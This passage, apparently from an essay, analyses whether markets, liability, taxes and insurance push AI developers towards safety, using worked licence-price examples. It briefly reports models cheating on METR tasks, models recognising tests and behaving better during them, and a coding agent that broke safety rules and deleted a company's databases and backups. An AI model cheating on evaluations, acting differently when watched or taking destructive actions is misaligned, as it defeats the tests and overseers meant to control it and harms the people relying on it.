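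When disclosure costs $3, the outcome also depends on how buyers interpret silence. If they assumed that any silent developer was the worst, the developer at $8 could charge only $18 by staying silent. Disclosing would raise its price by $4, more than the cost of disclosing. Greater suspicion among buyers can therefore lead to more disclosure at the same cost.

Unraveling also requires buyers to believe what developers publish. Daughety and Reinganum's hidden-care result assumes that a firm cannot prove how much care it took, which rules out unraveling. In their survey, they therefore treat whether a firm can communicate credibly, through a disclosure before the sale or a warning or recall after it, as a separate question from what the firm knows. Buyers must also know that the developer has measured the harm. Otherwise, silence could mean that the developer doesn't know the harm rather than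 that it is hiding a bad result, and a developer that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test. Frontier developers do publish system cards (reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards), but buyers still have to estimate harm from the test results before they can compare products by it.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unraveling with a simple laboratory game between a sender, who could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver, who had to act without knowing what a silent sender was hiding. They also asked the players about their beliefs to see whether senders anticipated the receivers' reactions.

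Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure stopped before it reached the worst news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing. Senders seem to have understood this. Those who withheld more acted consistently with how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Withholding was therefore a sensible response to trusting receivers, and not a sign that senders misunderstood the game.

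The same mistake would stop unraveling among the four developers even if disclosure were free. If buyers assumed that a silent developer was average, they would pay it $23.50 a licence. The developer with $8 of expected harm would lose $1.50 a licence by disclosing, and the one with $12 would lose $5.50, so both would stay silent. The developer at $8 would disclose only if buyers expected more than $8 of harm from a silent developer.

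Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when players did not get repeated feedback, which leaves some room for optimism. A company that buys software every month may learn what suppliers tend to leave out, and it can pay specialists to ask. To learn this from experience, though, buyers would have to find out repeatedly what silent developers had been hiding. That may happen quickly with a chatbot that invents citations, but most buyers would never get feedback about a danger that occurs once in a million uses. A laboratory game also cannot show how suspicious a procurement department would be with a large contract at stake.

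### What developers say about the market

Some people in the industry say the market already rewards safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this argument in a post on X on 15 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes him as writing that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask", which gives developers "a strong natural incentive" to align their models with users' wishes. He predicted that any lab that neglected this "will fall behind". Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026) reports that he expected trust and alignment to become the most important differences between competing models.

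Zuckerberg's example was Meta's Muse agent, which the company had held back for several months to make it safer and more secure. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he said Meta had not asked its competitors to do the same first. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar view at a conference that month. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he said market pressures would naturally hold companies accountable.

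Zuckerberg's argument is most convincing for failures that users can see. Somebody whose agent deletes the wrong files will look for another agent. The argument is less convincing for hidden or delayed harm, and it does not cover an agent that harms somebody else by doing exactly what its user asks. The Muse delay shows that a developer will sometimes wait without an industry agreement, but it does not show how much Meta was motivated by its customers rather than by legal risk. Zuckerberg cited "significant liability" as a second incentive, so he was not relying on reputation alone. Meta had experience with that risk, having agreed in August to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. By then, people had been using both products for well over a decade.

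Anthropic also presents safety as part of what it offers. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* notes that the company calls itself an "AI safety and research company" and says it aims to build reliable, interpretable and steerable systems. That description may appeal to customers, though it may also be meant for recruits, investors and governments. In its S-1, Anthropic warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned of lawsuits over harm caused by its models. These warnings describe what a failure might cost, in a document that has to list the risks to investors. They are weaker evidence than a finding that customers pay more for a safer model.

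The same filing gives a reason to doubt that reputation will be enough. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault. When the public blames every developer, the careless one bears only part of the loss. If the $6.5 million scandal in the licence example fell equally on ten developers, the one that caused it would lose $650,000. Carelessness would then be profitable unless it raised the annual chance of a scandal by more than 46 percentage points, compared with 5 if that developer bore the whole loss.

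Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown, and Zuckerberg was responding to that debate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic could hold this view and still believe that customers reward some safety. But if it expected them to reward a slower, more cautious developer enough to make up for falling behind, it would not need its competitors to slow down too.

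Some customers want a developer to be less cautious because its restrictions make the product worse for them. According to the Washington Examiner, the US Department of War alleged that Anthropic was unwilling to provide its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei said in February that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's demands.

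## The view that informed buyers would still pay for too little safety

Buyers who knew exactly how dangerous every AI system was would still pay only for safety that protects them. People who take this view accept that better information would help, but they think most of the problem would remain, because much of the harm from advanced AI falls on people who never bought it.

As Polinsky and Shavell point out, a pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas give customers food poisoning, but not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. They also mention Exxon, whose revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next. Revenue also depends on oil prices and other factors, so some drivers may well have boycotted Exxon, but too few to make its revenue fall.

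Askell and colleagues expect AI to harm many people who are not customers. Automation may benefit some people while others lose their jobs to it. An AI system used in critical infrastructure could hurt a large part of society if its reward function (the formula that defines what it aims for) were faulty. Future generations may suffer too, and they can't penalise a company that exists today. Several AI incidents in 2026 also harmed people who were not customers.

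A large enough disaster would also hurt customers, and Askell and colleagues suggest in a footnote that companies would then take it partly into account. But if a million licences together create the risk, one customer's refusal to buy removes only about a millionth of it, so even a well-informed customer has almost no reason to pay more for the safer version. Harm to buyers from other people's purchases therefore affects the price no more than harm to strangers does.

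Some harm to outsiders also hurts the buyer. The travel agency in Tsoy's model loses reputation when its chatbot misleads a traveller, so it will pay for a safer one. A buyer who is legally liable for harm the system does to others also has a reason to pay for safety.

### How much informing buyers would save

The licence example has so far included only the developer and the buyer. Suppose each licence also causes third parties $30 of expected harm with no care, $12 with medium care and $2 with high care.

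| Level of care | Production cost | Harm to the buyer | Harm to third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 30 | 52 |
| Medium | 13 | 4 | 12 | 29 |
| High | 19 | 2 | 2 | 23 |

When buyers can't see how much care the developer takes, it takes none, and each licence costs society $52. Informed buyers get medium care, which cuts that cost by $23, to $29. High care would save another $6, but buyers won't pay for it because it costs $6 more to produce and prevents only $2 of harm to them. The other $10 of harm it prevents would fall on strangers. Achieving that further $6 saving therefore requires a remedy other than informing buyers.

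If medium care does little for outsiders, leaving them with $28 of harm instead of $12, the total at medium care rises to $45. Informing buyers then saves only $7 and leaves a further $22 unsaved. The buyer values a harmless licence at $30, so each medium-care licence costs society $15 more than it is worth, even though the developer can still earn $13 on it.

These numbers are invented. Buyers' ignorance accounts for most of the problem in the first case and a small part of it in the second, although the only thing that changed was how far medium care protects outsiders. Ignorance and third-party harm contribute equally when medium care leaves outsiders with $20.50 of harm. People who blame buyers' ignorance and people who blame third-party harm disagree about the real split.

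Two examples that Askell and colleagues use for other purposes show how much the split can vary. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances or make drivers lose control. Drivers who pay for good brakes also protect pedestrians, which resembles the $12 case. Facial recognition is closer to the $28 case, or worse. A safeguard against using it to suppress political speech makes it less valuable to a government that buys it for that purpose. Microsoft called for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition.

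Frontier systems probably cause both kinds of harm. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is better for its user and for anyone who reads what the user writes, but a fraudster who pays for a chatbot is worse off if it refuses to help with fraud.

### Making the developer pay

If the developer has to pay for all the harm its product causes, buyers no longer need to know the risk, and nobody else outside the company has to estimate the harm in advance. In the first version of the licence example, a buyer who expects full compensation will pay $30 for the licence, however dangerous the product is. After production costs and damages, the developer loses $22 with no care, earns $1 with medium care and earns $7 with high care, so it chooses high care.

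In this example, liability to third parties alone would be enough to make the developer choose high care. Suppose buyers have no legal claim and cannot see how much care the developer takes, so the price is the same at every level of care. The developer then compares production costs plus damages to outsiders, which total $21 with high care and $40 or $25 with less. It chooses high care, which also makes its customers safer. This works only because the same precautions protect both groups, so a developer could still neglect a danger that affected only buyers.

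Liability also raises the price. Polinsky and Shavell point out that well-informed customers already consider the risk of food poisoning when they decide whether to buy a pizza, but ignore the risk that the delivery driver will hit a pedestrian. Unless the price includes the cost of those accidents, people will buy too many pizzas from sellers with dangerous drivers.

The main drawback is legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell cite a nationwide US survey in which victims received 46 cents of every dollar that defendants paid, and other studies with figures between 37 and 57 cents. They conclude that getting a dollar to a victim takes about a dollar in legal and administrative expenses. If victims then have to pass half of the money to their own insurers, those expenses come to two dollars for each dollar victims keep.

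If each dollar of harm leads to a dollar of expenses, liability to outsiders adds $2 to the cost of a high-care licence, for a total of $25. With informed buyers but no liability, the total would be $29 if medium care leaves outsiders with $12 of harm, and $45 if it leaves them with $28. Liability to outsiders therefore saves $4 more than information does in the first case and $20 more in the second. Letting buyers sue as well would add another $2 in expenses without making anyone safer in this example.

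Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion about real products. They think the case for liability to customers is weak for many widely sold products, but find a stronger case for liability to strangers.

Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that Polinsky and Shavell apply a stricter test to lawsuits than to markets. Polinsky and Shavell ask for proof that liability makes products safer than buyers and regulators already do, but their evidence for the influence of buyers is some figures on media coverage and a handful of products that lost sales. Few studies of liability exist, and two earlier reviews of them reached no firm conclusion. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study by Eads and Reuter, who interviewed executives of large firms and found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave manufacturers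 no clear direction.

Goldberg and Zipursky also point out that buyers learn of dangers late. Firestone's defective tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. They add that lawsuits sometimes uncover the dangers that newspapers then report, so without lawsuits buyers might have less to react to. They call this effect probable but do not measure it. If they are right, a comparison that treats liability and market pressure as separate underestimates what liability contributes.

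Goldberg and Zipursky also object on principle that, without liability, someone whose toaster caught fire could prove that the manufacturer had unreasonably neglected the risk and still receive nothing. But this dispute is about customers. Polinsky and Shavell would keep liability to bystanders, so the dispute has little effect on the case for making AI developers compensate people who aren't their customers.

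### Harm beyond a developer's means

A developer can't pay more in damages than it has. To give a sense of scale, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the US an estimated $16 trillion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes. Askell and colleagues expect such a company to give too little weight to catastrophic risks, because it can't lose more than it can pay.

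Suppose that all the third-party harm in the licence example comes from a possible $100 billion disaster, that care makes the disaster less likely, and that the developer could pay at most $10 billion. The developer then counts only a tenth of the third-party harm, or $3, $1.20 and $0.20 a licence at low, medium and high care. If it still bears all the harm to buyers, through damages or a lower price, its total costs are $25, $18.20 and $21.20. It therefore chooses medium care, as it would if buyers were informed and it had no liability to third parties. High care would be its cheapest choice only if it counted more than 40% of third-party harm.

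Buyers' information also matters again. If buyers can't see how much care the developer takes and have no legal claim, the developer compares $13, $14.20 and $19.20 and takes no care. So liability to outsiders can substitute for informed buyers only while the developer is rich enough to pay for most of the harm.

The cap can also remove the developer's financial reason to take precautions that would make a disaster smaller. Reducing the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion would save society $50 billion, but the developer would lose everything in either case.

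Harm that nobody can trace weakens liability in the same way. Askell and colleagues give the example of AI reducing people's trust in online sources, a harm so diffuse that a court could hardly hold any one company responsible. If victims can trace only a tenth of the harm to the developer, the developer again counts $3, $1.20 and $0.20. Courts could in principle multiply damages by ten in the cases that are traced. But they would first have to know the fraction, and the larger awards would exhaust the developer's assets sooner.

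Friedman's proposal addresses the asset limit. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. US states have similar arrangements for insurance companies, which pay into a fund that covers claims when one of them fails. Friedman hopes this would lead developers to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on audits.

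In the licence example, the industry as a whole would now bear all the third-party harm, but the careless developer would still lose only its own $10 billion. Its incentive changes only if its competitors can see that it is careless and make it stop. Competitors understand the technology better than buyers do, but a developer has good commercial reasons to keep secrets from them. Friedman suggests dividing the bill by riskiness, estimated from inputs such as computing power, model size and revenue. Testing models more carefully would not reduce any of these, so a large careful company could owe as much as a large careless one.

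Friedman's usual rule would be that competitors pay only once the developer at fault has nothing left, so that it cannot gamble with their money. A catastrophe on the scale of the pandemic might still exceed what the whole industry could pay. The scheme also does nothing about harm that victims cannot trace, and Friedman acknowledges that it would lose its force if courts rarely held developers liable in the first place. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would instead require developers to insure against catastrophes, partly because market pressure is weakest for accidents outside the customer relationship. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.)

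### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A government could avoid both limits by taxing expected harm. In the licence example, the tax would be $30, $12 or $2 a licence, depending on the level of care. The developer would pay before anything went wrong, so nobody would have to trace the harm afterwards or collect more than the developer owned. Economists call a charge for harm to others a Pigouvian tax.

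*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, finds that such taxes work poorly when developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risk. In its model, one developer can sell an AI system to N people over two periods. A user gets value u from the system and expects harm i from using it, so the developer charges u − i. Each sale also causes expected harm e to each of the N people. People can't avoid this harm by not buying, so their beliefs about e don't affect the price.

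Suppose each sale harms the developer as much as it harms any one member of the public. The developer will sell whenever u − i is at least its own estimate of e, but society gains only if u − i is at least (N + 1)e. As an invented example, let u = $30, i = $4 and the population be one million, and suppose each sale does three-thousandths of a cent of harm to every person. Each sale is then worth $26 to the two parties and does about $30 of harm in total. The developer still sells to the whole population, because it compares the $26 only with its own three-thousandths of a cent of harm.

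In another version of the model, buyers ignore the harm to themselves. The developer can then charge u instead of u − i, and it releases even riskier systems. Informed buyers therefore restrain the developer, but only to the extent that they expect to be harmed by their own use.

Guerreiro and colleagues first consider a tax on actual harm, which works like strict liability. If the developer and society agree about the risk, the developer makes the best decisions for society. But if the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay little tax and releases systems that society would hold back. Similarly, in the licence example, a developer that will have to pay for all harm but believes third-party harm is a tenth of its true size compares the same figures of $25, $18.20 and $21.20 as one that can pay only a tenth, so it also chooses medium care.

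A tax on expected harm uses the regulator's estimate, so the developer can't lower its tax by being optimistic. But the tax fails earlier, when the developer decides how many people should try the system in the first period. The results of this trial help decide whether everyone should get the system in the second period. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it sees more value in the trial and exposes too many people to the risk.

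In the model, the chance that a trial of μ people produces information is (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of people needed to be certain of an answer and α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, a developer that expects twice as much benefit per dollar of the trial's cost will run a trial four times as large, as long as the larger trial needs fewer than κ people.

The regulator could correct this by taxing optimistic developers more, if it knew how optimistic each one was. But developers that had to report their own beliefs would pretend to be pessimists to reduce their tax. A single rate has to suit the average developer, so it is generally wrong for individual ones. A simple tax still works in the second period, because the regulator can charge nothing for a beneficial system and take the entire price of a harmful one.

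Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator directly limit the number of people in the trial, then use the results to approve the system or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, and the approach works even when the developer couldn't pay for the damage. Developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In the paper's model, a developer does this only if it expects to suffer enough of the external harm itself, and even then its trial is larger than is best for society.

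The result depends on whose beliefs are right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the regulator exaggerates a danger and blocks a useful system, that counts as a success in their model. They accept that making developers pay for harm after it happens works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages.

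A regulator also needs its own estimate of the harm to set a limit, and a small trial may not improve that estimate much. By the rule of three, an accident-free trial of 3,000 people rules out only risks above about one in a thousand per person.

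## The view that nobody knows the expected harm, developers included

In the licence example, every level of care had an exact expected harm, and the developer knew the figure even when buyers did not. The developer of a real frontier system may have no such figure to disclose.

In section 1.4.2 of their paper, Askell and colleagues raise the possibility that even developers don't know the expected harm of their systems. They call the capacity to identify and measure the expected harms of particular AI systems "extremely limited", and they see little prospect of agreement on whether a given system is unsafe. Regulators who can't assess the risk may be too strict or too lax. Their definition of responsible development requires both that the risk be tolerable and that there be enough evidence for the estimate of it. By that standard, a developer can act irresponsibly by releasing a system without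 enough evidence about its risk, even if the system turns out to be harmless.

### From a test result to an expected harm

Tests before release mostly measure what a system can do. Turning a test result into an expected harm takes several more estimates. The table shows these estimates for the danger that criminals use a system to break into company networks. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Figure | Why it is hard to know |
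|---|---|---|
| Capability: how much the system adds to an attack's chance of success | 5 percentage points | A simulated network may not resemble a real one, and testers need to know how attackers would do without the system |
| Misuse: share of users who attempt an attack each year | 1 in 100,000 | Attackers hide what they are doing |
| Exposure: companies that each attack reaches | 4 | It depends on what software the victims have in common |
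| Severity: damage per company | $2.5 million | Victims often keep losses private, and the worst cases have no precedent |
| Safeguards: share of attempts that get past them | 1 in 10 | The developer can count the attempts it blocks, but not the ones it never notices |

Multiplying the five figures gives an expected harm of 50 cents per user per year, but each figure could be three times too high or too low. If all five were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the true harm could be as low as a fifth of a cent or as high as about $120. Independent errors would partly cancel out. If each figure has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result is about 4 cents to $5.80. The average over all the possibilities is about $1.50, three times the central estimate,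 because the true harm can be many dollars above 50 cents but no more than 50 cents below it.

Capability is probably the easiest of the five to test, but even those results are becoming hard to interpret. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raised the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and METR did not consider the figures robust. The cheating itself may matter more than the number of hours to somebody estimating harm.

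Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues write that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. They conclude that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. This undermines the rule of three, which works only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, running thousands more tests that it can recognise won't show how it behaves in use.

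Developers' public statements are similarly hard to turn into numbers. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's "critical" level of danger. A developer could say that whether it thought the chance was 2% or 60%. OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model had reached that level. But the level describes what Astra can do, so a buyer would still have to estimate the other four rows of the table.

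Anthropic is also unsure of its own judgement. According to NDTV Profit, the company said in its S-1 that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Boston 25 News quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Like the other warnings in the S-1, these are weaker evidence than METR's three figures.

### The same model in different hands

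A developer might also be unable to state the expected harm because much of it depends on how customers use the model. A model that controlled a national power grid, one of Askell and colleagues' examples, could cause a catastrophe, while the same model might do little damage if it only drafted emails.

The 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error accounted for $10 of the $12 expected harm from the licence used with no care. A law firm that checks every contract and catches nine out of ten serious errors has an expected harm of $3. Another buyer, who uses the software for deals in which a serious error costs $1 million, has an expected harm of $1,002. The developer can't put one figure on the sales page that is right for both buyers.

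Customers also decide what a system has access to. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent broke safety rules, but it could do so much damage only because the access token it used had too many permissions. Better information from the developer about the agent's error rate would not have been enough for PocketOS to work out how much it stood to lose.

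Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen has looked for such differences in the OECD's database of AI incidents. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he found that the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This is only a correlation among reported incidents, and the kinds of work that get less supervision may themselves be more dangerous.

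Information from developers is useful even if the harm depends on how a system is deployed. The harm a car does depends on its driver and the roads, yet crash tests still help people choose a car. A buyer of an AI system who knows how much harm an error would do can estimate the expected harm by multiplying that by the error rate the developer reports, as long as the developer's tests resemble the buyer's work. To choose between two models, the buyer may only need to know which fails less often at the same task.

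### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a strong incentive to estimate expected harm, because they lose money if premiums don't cover claims and lose customers if premiums are too high. How they treat AI is therefore a useful test of whether anybody can estimate its expected harm.

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies (summarised in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording much of the US industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from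 generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

These filings make the retreat look larger than it is. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of exclusions so far as limited. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that Verisk's form is optional and that traditional policies may still pay for some AI losses. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, adds that AIG adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and that Chubb can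 also use the exclusions. The broker Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to find other insurers if they did so.

Other insurers offer explicit AI cover, but with low limits and narrow terms. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Leading cyber insurers have confirmed that they cover security failures caused by AI, but Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. These policies also tend to be written for attacks by an intruder, so they might not pay when a customer's own AI agent deletes its files. According to Bloomberg Law, some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain.

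The largest developers want far more cover than this. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that they would buy billions of dollars of it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". CBS News reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1 that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* adds that the company might be unable to insure some of its liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

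### Why insurers hold back

This is partly because insurers have little history to learn from. Eling compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found annual growth rates from 29.7% to 62.2%. At the lower rate, the number of reports roughly doubles in three years; at the higher rate, it more than quadruples. He warns against treating either rate as an estimate of losses, because the counts also depend on how many people use AI and how many incidents get reported. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that misinformation dominates the recorded incidents, while lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. An insurer would therefore see very different risks in court cases than in incident reports.

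Insurers also worry that many customers will make claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 claims caused by an error at one AI provider.

Correlated losses would be a problem even if insurers knew the expected harm exactly. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a given year. Expected claims are $10 million. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million about once in 600 years. But if all the customers use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs $10 billion available to pay them.

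So an insurer's refusal to cover AI does not prove that the expected harm is unknown, or that developers know as little about it as everyone else. An insurer would also hold back if it feared that developers knew more than it did and that those with the most dangerous systems would be the keenest to buy cover. But a developer with convincing evidence of safety could show it to an insurer in confidence. If Lewin-Smith is right that the big developers want cover and can afford it, their evidence has not been enough to get them as much as they want. This gives some support to the view that developers don't know the risk of a catastrophe either, although the danger of simultaneous claims may be enough to explain the shortage of cover.

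Insurers seem able to make usable estimates for smaller failures. Eling considers operational errors insurable if they have clear causes and limited losses. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often use simulations to estimate how likely errors are before selling an AI policy. The claim that nobody knows the expected harm is therefore much more convincing for rare disasters than for everyday mistakes.

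### Whether premiums or bond prices could reveal the risk

If insurers charged developers according to the danger their systems pose, buyers might be able to compare premiums instead of studying test results. At present, there is often no separate premium for AI risk. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is in policies that neither mention nor exclude it.

A separate premium would also leave out losses above the policy's limit. If a developer had a 1% annual chance of causing $10 million of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion, the expected harm would be $100.1 million a year. If its policy paid at most $50 million for each event, the insurer would expect to pay only $150,000 a year, or about 0.15% of the expected harm. Halving the chance of the larger disaster would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but the insurer's expected payments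 by only $25,000.

Premiums also reflect competition between insurers. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers underpricing risk to win market share and encouraging customers to hide information. Supporters have found insurers auditing their customers, enforcing safety rules and paying for safety research. For frontier AI, Trout favours a single insurer that would cover only catastrophic risks and would ideally be owned by the developers it insures. Such an insurer could compare developers' private information and would have no competitors to undercut. But buyers would learn from the comparison only if the insurer published the results.

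*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes having investors price the risk instead, through catastrophe bonds like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it as collateral, and the AI developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of the collateral, which would go towards the damage.

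The coupon equals the expected annual loss plus a multiple of that loss to compensate investors for the risk. The commentary assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could cover the coupons on roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Insurers quoted by Hindustan Times say the biggest AI companies may be building up far larger liabilities, in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

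The 2% is the commentary's own estimate. Once the bonds were trading, people could try to estimate the expected loss from the coupon, but they would need to know the multiple, which was roughly 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds. A 12% coupon would mean an expected loss of 4% if the multiple were 2, and 2% if it were 5. Bonds for two systems could therefore have the same coupon even if one system were twice as dangerous, because investors were more cautious about the other.

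Comparing developers' coupons would avoid some of this difficulty, because investors' general caution affects every coupon. Under the proposal, each developer would pay a surcharge calculated from an independent index of its safety practices. But buyers could learn from that surcharge only what the index's assessors already know. The disclosures and audits needed to build the index might be more informative than the coupon.

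The commentary also suggests that if the bonds didn't sell, it would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators assumed. It could be, but investors may have other reasons to stay away. An AI disaster would probably also bring down AI shares, so investors would lose money on both at once. They may also distrust the trigger for payment. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, allows faster payment, but the event may not correspond to a real catastrophe. Paying out when industry-wide losses pass a certain level avoids arguments about which developer was to blame, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

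Singh reports in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that the insurance industry is considering catastrophe bonds of up to $1 billion for data centres, mainly to cover natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. The first catastrophe bonds to reach the AI industry may therefore provide no information about its models.

### When developers and buyers are equally ignorant

Some ignorance about expected harm need not distort a market if buyers and developers share it. In Daughety and Reinganum's idealised market, suppose that medium care leaves an expected harm of either $1 or $7 per licence. If both sides think these equally likely, they expect $4 of harm. A risk-neutral buyer still pays $26, and the developer still chooses medium care. Publishing everything the developer knows would change neither the price nor the level of care.

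Problems arise when the shared belief is wrong. If both sides think that every harm is a quarter of its true size, the developer takes no care, as it did when only buyers were mistaken. Each licence then costs $22 in production and harm instead of $17. The developer can't correct its customers because it makes the same mistake. Strict liability doesn't help at first, since the developer expects to pay only a quarter of the damages it will owe. If accidents are common, it will learn its mistake from the damages it pays, but if the harm is a rare disaster, it may not learn until the disaster has happened.

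Research could correct the mistake, but developers have weak incentives to pay for it. Suppose the harm figures in the licence example are equally likely to be correct or four times too low. The average total cost per licence is then $40 with no care, $23 with medium care and $24 with high care, so the developer chooses medium care. If a study settled the question, the developer would choose medium care if the figures were correct, at a total cost of $17, and high care if they were too low, at a total cost of $27. The average would be $22, so the study would save $1 per licence.

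A developer that sells 100,000 licences would pay up to $100,000 for this study. If ten developers of that size sell similar licences, the study is worth $1 million to them together, but if it costs $500,000, none will pay for it alone. A developer that commissioned it could try to keep the results from competitors, but its customers would then have no reason to pay more for the extra care. If buyers can't see how much care a developer takes and it isn't liable, it will take the minimum whatever the study finds.

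Testing also takes time. Askell and colleagues expect it to be especially expensive for companies that gain a lot by being first to market, though they acknowledge that late entrants often do better. Developers hold the lead for a median of only seven weeks, so a competitor may overtake one that spends two months studying a new model before releasing it.

Daughety and Reinganum discuss how liability affects whether a firm investigates its product. If strict liability fully compensates customers, they don't care what the firm discloses, and the firm investigates only to forecast how much compensation it will owe. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to find out exactly how large one would be. In some of the models they review, compulsory disclosure can also discourage firms from testing at all.

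### What developers still know

Even if developers don't know the expected harm, they have a great deal of information that their customers lack, including incident reports, failed internal tests and how often people get around the safeguards, and they can profit from it. Suppose the harm from a licence is equally likely to be $4, $8 or $12. Buyers expect $8 and pay $22. An internal test then rules out the $4 figure, so the developer expects $10 of harm. If the developer doesn't disclose the result, it collects $22 for a licence that buyers would value at $20 if they knew. It therefore has a reason to withhold the result, even though it is still unsure how dangerous the product is.

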